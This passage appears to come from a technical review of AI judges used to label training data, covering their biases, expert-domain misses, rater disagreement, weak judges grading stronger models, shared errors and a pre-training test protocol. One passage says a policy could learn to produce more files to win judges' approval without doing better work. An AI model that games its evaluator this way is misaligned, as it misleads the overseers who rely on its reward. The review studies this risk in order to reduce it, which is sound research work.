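Some features should not affect a judge's choice, and the clearest example is the order of the two answers. To test for this bias, researchers show the judge every pair in both orders and count how often the answer in each position wins. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran this test on 21 judges with questions from MT-Bench. The favoured position won 50.2% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest share, and 69.2% with Qwen 3 8B, the highest. Larger and newer models generally did better, but not consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points away from an even split, while GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away and DeepSeek V3.2 was 9.4.

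Running the same query again doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 because they repeated the same biased verdicts. Averaging over both orders removes the bias, but a judge whose preference flips with the order then produces a near-tie, which carries little information.

Length is harder to test, because longer answers often contain more. A good test adds filler to an answer to see whether the judge prefers the padded version, then cuts useful material to see whether the judge prefers the original. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026), which is not the Thakur et al. paper with the same main title, reports both tests on five judges. On padded answers, where zero is neutral and a positive score favors padding, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter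 version (−0.12) and GPT-4o had almost no preference (−0.04). Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) preferred the padded version. The larger Gemini model had the stronger bias, so a more capable judge won't necessarily be less biased. When the test removed real content, GPT-4o and Claude still preferred the complete answer.

Norman and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion. They found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers for every judge. That is suspiciously low, since even an unbiased judge should often prefer the longer answer when the extra length is useful. Opposite effects may have canceled out. If a program swaps the answers but not the recorded lengths, a preference for length counts as positive in one order and negative in the other. The padding test avoids this problem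 because it tracks which answer was actually longer.

Length bias probably depends on how developers trained the judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of the four judges it tested, but not in Skywork. For judges that assess images as well as text, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length bias was a bigger problem than position bias.

A judge can be tested for style bias by changing an answer's formatting or tone, keeping its content, and seeing whether the verdict changes. A changed verdict does not necessarily show that the judge departs from human preferences, because people care about style too. When Sun and colleagues compared verdicts on data analyses in DSArena, users gave more weight to visual content and page count than the judges did. The judges more often chose the analysis that had made more tool calls (67.9% of the time, against 60.6% for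 users) and the one that had produced more files (71.7%, against 64.9%). Extra files may go with thorough work, but a policy could easily learn to produce them without improving the analysis. The judges were all recent models, so greater capability had not eliminated these differences.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to separate deserved preference from bias. When strong judges preferred their own answers, it was mostly because those answers were right. But when Qwen2.5-72B got a maths problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer such errors, but were more likely to choose their own answer when they did.

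Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a judge that can't solve a problem might be fooled by any wrong answer, not just its own. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much the judge's preference dropped. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. The remaining bias can grow with model size, however. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters favoured their own wrong answers over another model's by 2.8, 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found that shorter step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects and sometimes made Qwen models worse. Both studies used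 models that are now old.

When a weak judge labels pairs of answers from a stronger policy, it may prefer the answer that reads more like its own writing, particularly if the two models come from the same family. This isn't self-preference in the strict sense, because the policy wrote both answers. Judges may also favour models that share their mistakes.

### Expert work

The sharpest disagreement between an AI judge and people comes from a legal exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. For the written part, each model drafted a legal judgment. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

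| Author of the draft | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Committee's mark for legal provisions | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee gave every draft 0 out of 30 for legal provisions, partly because of references to laws that did not exist or did not apply. GPT-4o gave each of the three drafts 28. The marking scheme fixed the weights, so a difference in weights can't explain this gap; the judge missed the legal errors. The two were close on the language of the two better drafts, where GPT-4o gave each 8 out of 10 and the committee gave each 7. The committee noticed that the drafts looked convincing at first, so fluency can mislead people too, but it read on and found the errors.

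Three drafts and one judge from 2024 are too few to show how often this happens. The researchers also didn't test GPT-4o on the exam, so it's unclear whether it was weaker than the models it graded. Still, this kind of miss is a concern with weak judges, which may not know enough to tell a real statute from an invented one even when given a reference answer.

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, ran a much larger study with a more ambiguous result. Forty-seven business experts wrote 413 tasks from their own experience, such as planning a decision that needs a German works council's agreement. Six language models answered each task, and two experts independently graded every answer using a checklist, scores from 1 to 5 for five qualities, and a ranking. The grading took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro then graded all the answers in the same three ways.

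The experts often disagreed with each other. Kendall's tau, a measure that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged only 0.34 between pairs of experts. It was 0.47 between the judge and an individual expert, and 0.54 between the judge and the experts' average. But the judge exaggerated the differences between models. On the 1-to-5 scale, the experts' average scores ranged from 3.04 for the worst model to 4.14 for the best, and the judge's ranged from 2.72 to 4.54.

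Arnal and colleagues treat the judge's higher correlation as a by-product of this exaggeration. Exaggeration alone can't explain it, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the answers, and tau depends only on order. A more likely reason is that the judge is less noisy than one expert, which makes it easier to agree with. The exaggeration would matter if the judge's scores were used directly as the training reward. The judge's range is about 1.65 times as wide as the experts', and multiplying every reward by 1.65 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the penalty $\beta$ by 1.65. The exaggeration matters less on the labelling route, where the judge only picks the better of two answers.

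The experts agreed more about the checklists, with a tau of 0.43, than about which answer they preferred. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that people agree more readily about the parts of an answer than about the whole. But judges can still get narrow questions wrong. In the psychosis study, they did poorly at spotting when a reply embellished the user's story.

### Stories, jokes and tact

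Creative writing has no equivalent of statutes, so it is less clear what a judge could fail to know. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to comment on short stories. Three small models, trained on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback, provided the reward. Their scores correlated at 0.43 with new human ratings of how constructive the feedback was, compared with 0.38 for a panel of language-model judges. Both correlations are modest and the difference is small, but the small models did at least as well as the panel because they had learned from the people whose taste they were predicting.

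The human raters judged whether the feedback identified the story's biggest problem, was specific to the story, would improve the story if followed, and gave encouragement where it was due. Stahl and colleagues left encouragement out of the reward because they could evaluate it on only one of their three collections of stories. That was a reasonable technical decision, but it was also a choice about values, because it left the reward with no component for kindness.

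Recognising humour is also different from judging how much it matters to a user. In one of the pairs that Cao and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a user asks whether 1 + 1 is 11. The first reply gives the right answer and treats 11 as a playful joke, while the second explains the difference between adding digits and putting them side by side. Of the 21 judges, 19 rated the first reply funnier and 18 rated the second more rigorous. The human voter preferred the second, but another user might have wanted the joke more than the explanation. This one example doesn't show whether judges can tell a good joke from a bad one, which is a harder test.

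How a judge weighs kindness against candour matters when the two conflict. Suppose someone asks whether their first novel is ready to send to agents, and it isn't. One reply praises the dialogue and wishes them luck, and the other says the first fifty pages need to go. Any competent judge can identify the warmer reply and the franker one. The writer may prefer the first reply today but, after thirty rejections, wish they had received the second. A judge that gives empathy more weight than correctness, as Gemma 3 27B appears to, would tend to reward the praise.

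### When people want different things

Developers usually merge several ratings into one label, which makes a split among raters easy to miss. Research by He and colleagues showed that merging can also make a judge appear to match or beat people when it doesn't. Developers can find a split by keeping the ratings separate and measuring the judge's agreement with each group of raters.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared AI scores with the ratings of two human panels on 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The scores of a judge with 32 billion parameters had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A developer who tested the judge against only one panel would have found it decent or useless, depending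 on the panel.

Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not guessing. But the experts' ratings didn't predict theirs. The choice of system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings of summaries, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is no more than chance would produce. The article being summarised explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings. Their ratings therefore didn't show which system summarised better. Before using a panel's labels, a developer should check that they distinguish between the answers being compared.

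Expertise may not have caused the difference, because the experts rated twice and saw one another's scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. Narayanan also checked 13 datasets used for validating judges and found that few release separate ratings of the same items from two identifiable groups. Without such ratings, nobody can measure whether a judge agrees more with raters from one country, religion or political party than with those from another.

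The evidence on culture is mostly indirect. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared judges with each other across several languages. The judges agreed fairly well on whether a reply to a violent request was a refusal, but poorly on whether a reply was culturally sensitive. Judges that disagree can't all match the same group of people. On politics, Cao and colleagues cite the 2023 study OpinionQA, which found that language models represent human viewpoints unevenly.

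Even perfect information about a split doesn't protect the minority during training. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the two answers are equally likely at the start, and the labels reflect the split exactly. The reward model then scores A higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. In general, if a share $p$ of people prefer A, the optimal policy favours it by a ratio of

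$$\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ this is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so when the policy gives one of these two answers, it gives B less than 2% of the time. A judge that always votes with the majority makes this worse, because its labels imply that everybody prefers A. This hardly matters for a spelling mistake, but on a contested moral question it means 40% of people almost never get the answer they prefer.

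A developer can test whether the judge detects when people disagree by collecting ten or more ratings for each of a few hundred pairs of answers, then comparing the judge's probability for each answer with the share of people who chose it. Making the trained model reflect that disagreement requires a further step, such as using a separate reward for each group or training the model to ask users what they want.

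### Preferences and values

When people judge refusals, their preferences can differ greatly from their values. A judge can easily detect that a model declined to say how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Whether it should have declined depends on who asks such questions and why, and on how much harm to one person would outweigh the benefit to many others. Anthropic's early crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies, so their preferences were a poor guide to when a model should decline.

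Cases like this support the argument that preferences are an incomplete guide to values. A rater's choice depends on what the rater knows, and DSArena's users sometimes chose the less correct of two reports because it had better charts. The choice also depends on when the rater is asked, as with the novelist. Raters express only their own preferences, so a rater may approve of a message that helps them deceive someone who has no say in the rating. Labels also don't record reasons, so a person who rejects a reply as cruel produces the same label as a person who rejects it as too long, though only the first objected on moral grounds.

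Defenders of preferences reply that each of these objections rests on some other preference. Choosing the prettier report looks like a mistake because the user would presumably have chosen differently after learning about the error. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. On this view, the way to fix bad preference data is to collect better data, from raters with more time and knowledge or from users some months after they took the advice. The defenders' political argument is that if people's choices don't determine what counts as a good answer, someone else does, probably the company that trains the model.

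The reply is convincing about factual errors, but weaker where well-informed people still disagree or where the people affected are not among the raters. More facts won't determine exactly how much candour a developer should give up for kindness, and someone still has to decide which facts are relevant and what counts as careful reasoning. Written principles also depend on someone's choices, but they make those choices visible. Developers on either side of the argument have reason to change the question that raters answer. "A year from now, which reply would you be glad to have received?" measures something closer to a user's needs than "Which do you prefer?" does, and a judge can learn to predict the answers in the same way.

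### What a more capable judge would fix

A more capable judge would help most clearly with expert work, where it would know more real statutes and find more false claims. In Narayanan's test, as judges from one model family grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, their correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but their correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

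Even where the standard is clear, making a judge larger can stop improving its accuracy. Among the Qwen3.5 judges that Cao and colleagues tested, agreement with the datasets' labels was 63.8% at 4 billion parameters, 70.8% at 27 billion and 69.1% at 397 billion. The best judge in the study, Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, reached 72.7%. Refitting the weights with about 35,000 labels across the 17 datasets raised the 4-billion model to 69.5%, slightly above the unadjusted 397-billion model. With 256 labels per dataset, the 4-billion model reached 67.8%.

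Training can also matter more than size. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to follow explicit criteria, to ignore changes in order, length and format, and to give consistent verdicts whether it scored answers one at a time or in pairs. Its agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 64.8%. Removing the training stage aimed at surface biases reduced agreement by only 1.1 points, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

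A developer with a weak judge can therefore correct many of its misses without a stronger model. Showing the judge both orders corrects for position, testing it with padded answers helps identify judges to avoid, and a few hundred labels can bring its weights closer to people's. Gaps in knowledge are harder to fix, because the policy may know things that the judge does not, and reweighting doesn't help with an attribute the judge can't assess. Cao and colleagues recommend that developers specify which attributes a judge should put first and how it should resolve conflicts between them. Otherwise, the judge's standards will depend on who happened to supply the labels and on the weights it already had.

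## Testing a judge on answers from a stronger model

The main argument for weak judges is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Someone who has given up on a sudoku can still confirm that a finished grid is correct by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. If every task were like this, a judge could safely supervise a policy well beyond its own ability. In practice, whether it can do so depends on how much of the evidence needed to check an answer is in the answer itself.

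### When checking is easier

A stronger model's solution is easier for a weaker judge to check when every step is written out. One MT-Bench question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The benchmark's reference answer, which GPT-4 wrote, treated −1 times 3 as +3, got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on one line. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) showed that the true area is 3. A judge that couldn't have recalled the area formula could still catch the multiplication error. Similarly, a judge can follow a long proof line by line without being able to invent it.

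Programs can be even easier to check. A judge that couldn't write a fast sorting program can run one on ten thousand random lists and confirm that each list comes out in order with nothing missing. The judge's own ability hardly matters when it can rely on tests like these, although a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

The argument fails when nothing in the answer reveals the flaw. Another question in *No Free Labels* asks how a two-year lease of phones for sales staff affects a business's accounts under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard. IFRS 16 normally puts leased items on the balance sheet, but it allows a simpler treatment if the lease lasts 12 months or less, or if the items have a low value. An answer might rule out the simpler treatment because two years is longer than 12 months, then apply the normal one correctly. A judge could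 check every calculation and find nothing wrong, but an accountant would see that the phones qualify for the simpler treatment because they are cheap. The judge has to know the rule already to catch the mistake, and a judge that knows the rule could probably have answered the question.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 business and finance questions written by experts. They collected answers from six models, had three analysts mark each answer, and dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models acted as judges, choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The judges had also answered the questions, so the researchers could compare each judge's agreement with the analysts (kappa) on questions it had got right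 and questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | Kappa on questions it answered correctly | Kappa on questions it answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Qwen judged poorly throughout, but the other four judges did much worse on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. The margins of error are wide, up to ±0.15.

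The experiment largely rules out the possibility that judges do worse on questions they can't answer because the answers to such questions are harder for anyone to grade. When GPT-4o was also given a correct answer written by a person, its kappa on the questions it had got wrong rose to 0.80, close to its 0.86 on the others.

Asking the judge to write its own answer first, which is often recommended, widened the split. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on the questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.28 to 0.14 on the rest. Its overall kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.64, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have counted the change as an improvement.

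Krumdick and colleagues expect a weak judge's verdicts to get worse as the policy pulls further ahead. They didn't vary that gap directly, but there is a simple reason to expect it. A pair carries information about correctness only if one answer is right and the other is wrong. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, two independent answers split this way with probability

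$$2p(1-p),$$

which is 50% at $p = 0.5$ but under 10% at $p = 0.95$. Questions that the policy has mastered therefore stop producing useful pairs.

Suppose a judge can solve half of the training questions. On useful pairs, it picks the right answer 90% of the time for those questions and 60% of the time for the others. Early in training, the policy's accuracy is 50% on the questions the judge can solve and 10% on the rest, and the judge is right on 82% of all useful pairs. Later, the policy's accuracy rises to 95% and 50%. The same judge is now right on only 65% of useful pairs, because 84% of them come from questions it can't solve.

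### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on pairs of this kind. GPT-4o answered hard questions several times each, and the researchers kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. This gave 350 pairs, of which 154 test college-level knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 maths and 42 programming. Both answers in a pair come from GPT-4o, so differences in style reveal little about which is correct. The judge sees each pair in both orders and scores a point only if its two verdicts together favour the correct answer, so contradictory verdicts score nothing. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25% on average, and one that guessed once per pair and kept the same answer in both orders would score 50%.

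With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3% and Llama 3.1 8B 40.9%. Models trained to reason at length did better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1%, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high one. These scores date from 2024 and early 2025. A current judge would probably score much higher on the same pairs, but the models being trained now also make subtler mistakes than GPT-4o did.

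The comparison between judging and solving has held up better over time than the scores. Tan and colleagues had four models attempt the same problems from scratch. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B scored within about two points of their judging scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro did somewhat better as a judge, with 47% against 40% as a solver. These results weaken the argument that checking is easier than solving more than the scores suggest, because the judge chose between only two answers, while the solver often had ten options or none.

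The results also differed by subject. All four models were better at judging maths than at doing it. GPT-4o, for example, solved 59% of the maths problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. In programming, all four were worse at judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. There were only 42 programming problems, so the programming figures are rough. The judges read the programs without running them, so they didn't have the test results that make code easy to check. A developer who wants that benefit has to let the judge run tests.

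When the researchers built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell to 44.8%. GPT-4o, which had done worse than Claude on the original pairs, got the best score, 53.9%. The second set is biased against Claude because it contains only questions on which Claude was inconsistent, but useful training pairs have the same bias against the policy. This is only one comparison between two old models, but it suggests that a slightly weaker judge from another family can sometimes judge a policy's answers better than the policy can.

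Specialised training can also make up for a lack of general ability. A reward model that the company Skywork built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, higher than GPT-4o, whose answers it was judging. Part of the gain comes from the scoring rule, because a reward model scores each answer separately and so can't contradict itself when the order of the answers changes. The rest is evidence that a small judge can learn to assess a stronger model, at least on tasks with known answers.

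### When a judge overrules the reference answer

A judge's own beliefs can interfere with its grading even when the prompt includes a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 judges to mark a candidate answer correct if it matched the reference. They then swapped the reference for a false one of the same type, such as another person's name, and included candidates that matched the false reference. The task was as easy as before, since the judge still only had to compare two answers.

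On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% with randomly chosen false ones, where guessing would give 50%. The judges often rejected candidate answers that matched the reference they were given. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Larger models were not reliably better, and step-by-step prompts or more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. Training a model to reason helped a lot. With false references, the ordinary version of Qwen 3 30B scored 49.3% and the reasoning version scored 85.2%.

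The judges were told not to overrule the reference, though doing so may seem sensible when the reference is false. For a developer with a weak judge, the bigger worry is that the judge will overrule a correct reference because the judge itself is wrong. The study is mildly reassuring on this point, because on questions that a judge had answered wrongly, it graded with almost the same accuracy whether the reference was the true answer or its own wrong one. Judges apparently resist references that contradict well-known facts much more than references that contradict their own mistakes. This fits the large gains that Krumdick and colleagues saw from correct references.

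### The shelf life of a trained judge

Developers often train a judge on examples of good verdicts, and those examples can only include answers from existing models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such judges evaluate answers from stronger models.

The researchers used two collections of questions with known answers: DeepScaleR, which contains olympiad-style maths problems, and the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. Nine models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, four older or smaller models, which the researchers called weak, got between 17% and 26% of answers right. Five newer or larger models, which they called strong, got between 42% and 50%. For each group, they built pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model, using the same questions for both groups so that neither had an easier set.

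The researchers then trained three models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B. GPT-4o supplied sample verdicts with reasoning, which they sorted into right and wrong. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the judge to imitate the right verdicts, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to favour right verdicts over wrong ones, and a third version combined the two methods. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it chose the correct answer in both orders of presentation.

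The study has two main measures:

$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

The label on Acc shows which group's answers the judge is assessing, and the label on $J$ shows which group's answers it was trained on. So $J_{\text{weak}}$ is a judge trained on weak models' answers, though it isn't necessarily a weak judge. FutureProof is the change in that judge's accuracy when it goes from assessing weak models' answers to assessing strong models' answers, and a negative value means it gets worse. RefreshAdvantage is how much more accurate a judge is on strong models' answers if it was trained on them rather than on weak models' answers.

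With the combined training, for example, Mistral 24B scored 71.4% on weak models' answers and 65.2% on strong models' answers, so its FutureProof is −6.2 points. A second copy, trained on strong models' answers, scored 71.1% on them, so RefreshAdvantage is +5.9 points. The table gives results for DeepScaleR questions the judges had not seen in training. Each cell for a trained judge shows FutureProof, then RefreshAdvantage. The untrained column shows the change in the original model's accuracy from weak to strong answers.

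| Judge | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 | −4.2 / +0.3 | −5.5 / +7.0 | −3.2 / +4.0 |
| Ministral 8B | −4.7 | −4.0 / +2.0 | −1.6 / +4.3 | −3.5 / +7.6 |
| Mistral 24B | −2.7 | −0.9 / +1.1 | −3.2 / +4.4 | −6.2 / +5.9 |

Every trained judge got worse on stronger models' answers and improved with retraining. The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on stronger models' answers (FutureProof) and gained 1.3 to 4.4 points from retraining (RefreshAdvantage).

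Singh and colleagues conclude that judges generalise poorly to newer models, but the untrained models' scores suggest a different reason for the fall. On average, the trained judges lost 3.6 points on DeepScaleR, and the untrained models, which had no training to go out of date, lost 3.5. Strong models' answers are evidently harder to judge whatever the judge was trained on, probably because their mistakes are less obvious. Retraining is still worth doing, since it gained 4.1 points on average, enough to cancel the loss.

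Retraining also did little harm to performance on weak models' answers. On these, judges trained on strong models' answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weak models' answers. Giving an existing judge some extra training on strong models' answers takes less compute than full retraining but was less successful. On new DeepScaleR questions, it raised the three judges' accuracy by only 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 for full retraining with the same method, though Singh and colleagues describe it favourably.

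New questions lowered judge performance more than new models did. On fresh answers, the Mistral 24B judge with combined training on strong answers scored 81.3% for questions from its training data and 71.1% for new questions. A developer who tests a trained judge on familiar questions will therefore overestimate how well it handles new ones.

All of these tasks have a checkable answer, and the judges had instructions to ignore style. The study therefore doesn't show how well a judge can assess tact, humour or fairness when a stronger model writes the answers. The gap in strength was also modest. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B belong to the weak group, so they were weaker than the strong models they judged, but Mistral 24B came from the same model line as one of the strong models.

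### Shared mistakes

A judge is unlikely to object to a policy's mistake if it would have made the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models that had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

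Suppose the policy gets 85 of 100 questions right and the judge would get 70 right. Both are right on 65, only the policy is right on 20, only the judge is right on 5, and both are wrong on 10. At the 60% rate, they give the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10. If the judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own, it approves 65 + 6 = 71 answers and rates the policy at 71% instead of 85%. It makes systematic errors, rejecting the 20 correct answers to questions it would get wrong and approving the 6 wrong answers it shares with the policy.

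Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they graded other models against one model's answers. The judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Real judges also read the reasoning in an answer and can change their minds, so the example is closer to a worst case than to a prediction of what would usually happen.

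Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested real judges. They first needed a way to measure how similar two models are. Raw agreement won't do, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

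This has the same form as Cohen's kappa. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, using the probability that each gives to every option. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ on questions with $n$ options,

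$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{n-1}.$$

A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. In the example above, with four options, the expected agreement is 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 / 3, or 0.61. The observed agreement is 0.71, so CAPA is 0.10/0.39, about 0.26.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This correlation is partly justified, because accurate models and a good judge are similar partly in being right. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, ranked two models in the wrong order. It marked 71% of the answers from the smaller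 Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

A judge that is less similar to the policy is more likely to catch the policy's mistakes, and the policy may also learn more from the judge's labels. Goel and colleagues tested the second idea by training student models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

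The supervisors were "weak" only in that they were smaller than the students. After training on each task, they were more accurate than the students, averaging 79.2% against the students' initial 75.1%. The students still ended up ahead, at 82.5%. They also picked up some abilities that only the supervisors had. When a supervisor got a question right and a student trained on the true answers got it wrong, the student trained by the supervisor was right 42% of the time. The supervisors gave answers rather than comparing them, so the result may not carry over to preference labels.

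Dissimilar judges may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in separate data, even after accounting for models that shared a company or an underlying design. Faulty answer keys could exaggerate this trend. If a benchmark marks a correct answer as wrong, good models will all give that answer and appear to make the same mistake. As models make fewer real errors, these questions account for a larger share of their apparent ones.

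The problem persists in newer work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

A weaker judge from another family may share fewer of the policy's mistakes than a judge as capable as the policy would, but it makes more mistakes of its own. Neither study shows which effect is larger for any particular pair of models, so the developer has to measure it.

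### A test to run before training

The test needs questions that resemble the training prompts, have known answers, and were not used to train the judge. The policy answers each question several times, and the developer keeps one right and one wrong answer from every question that has both. The judge also tries to solve each question itself, perhaps eight times, and the developer counts a question as solvable if most of those attempts are right. The judge then compares the two answers in each pair, in both orders. With 300 solvable and 300 unsolvable pairs, an accuracy of about 70% in either group has a margin of error of around five points.

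The developer should record three outcomes for each group: right in both orders, wrong in both orders, and switched. Benchmarks that count only the first can make very different judges look the same. Suppose two judges are each right in both orders on 40% of the unsolvable pairs. One switches on 45% and is wrong on 15%, while the other switches on 10% and is wrong on 50%. Averaging over the two orders turns the switches into near-ties, so the first judge gives 40 clear labels that are correct for every 15 that are wrong. The second gives 40 correct for every 50 wrong, and training on its labels would make the policy worse on those questions.

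Another useful check is how often the policy's wrong answer matches the judge's own answer. A high rate suggests that the two models share mistakes, in which case a judge from another model family may do better even if it is slightly less accurate overall.

Some expert tasks have no answer key, but an expert can make pairs with a known winner by taking a good answer from the policy and adding one serious error. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the developer can check whether it had the relevant knowledge by asking it directly about the disputed point, such as whether a two-year lease on cheap phones qualifies for the simpler accounting treatment. For taste or values, the only check is to compare the judge's choices with people's.

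Like an agreement rate, these results go out of date as the policy improves. A developer can roughly estimate the loss in accuracy by running the same test on an older judge, once with answers from models of its own generation and once with answers from the current policy. If the older judge's accuracy on unsolvable questions falls from 65% to 50%, the current judge's accuracy may well fall by a similar amount by the time the next model is ready.

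## Training on a fixed set of labels from a weak judge

A model trained by a judge that gets a third of its verdicts wrong can turn out better than the judge, or it can learn the judge's mistakes. Which happens depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as their number. This is easiest to see when the judge's labels stay fixed throughout training.

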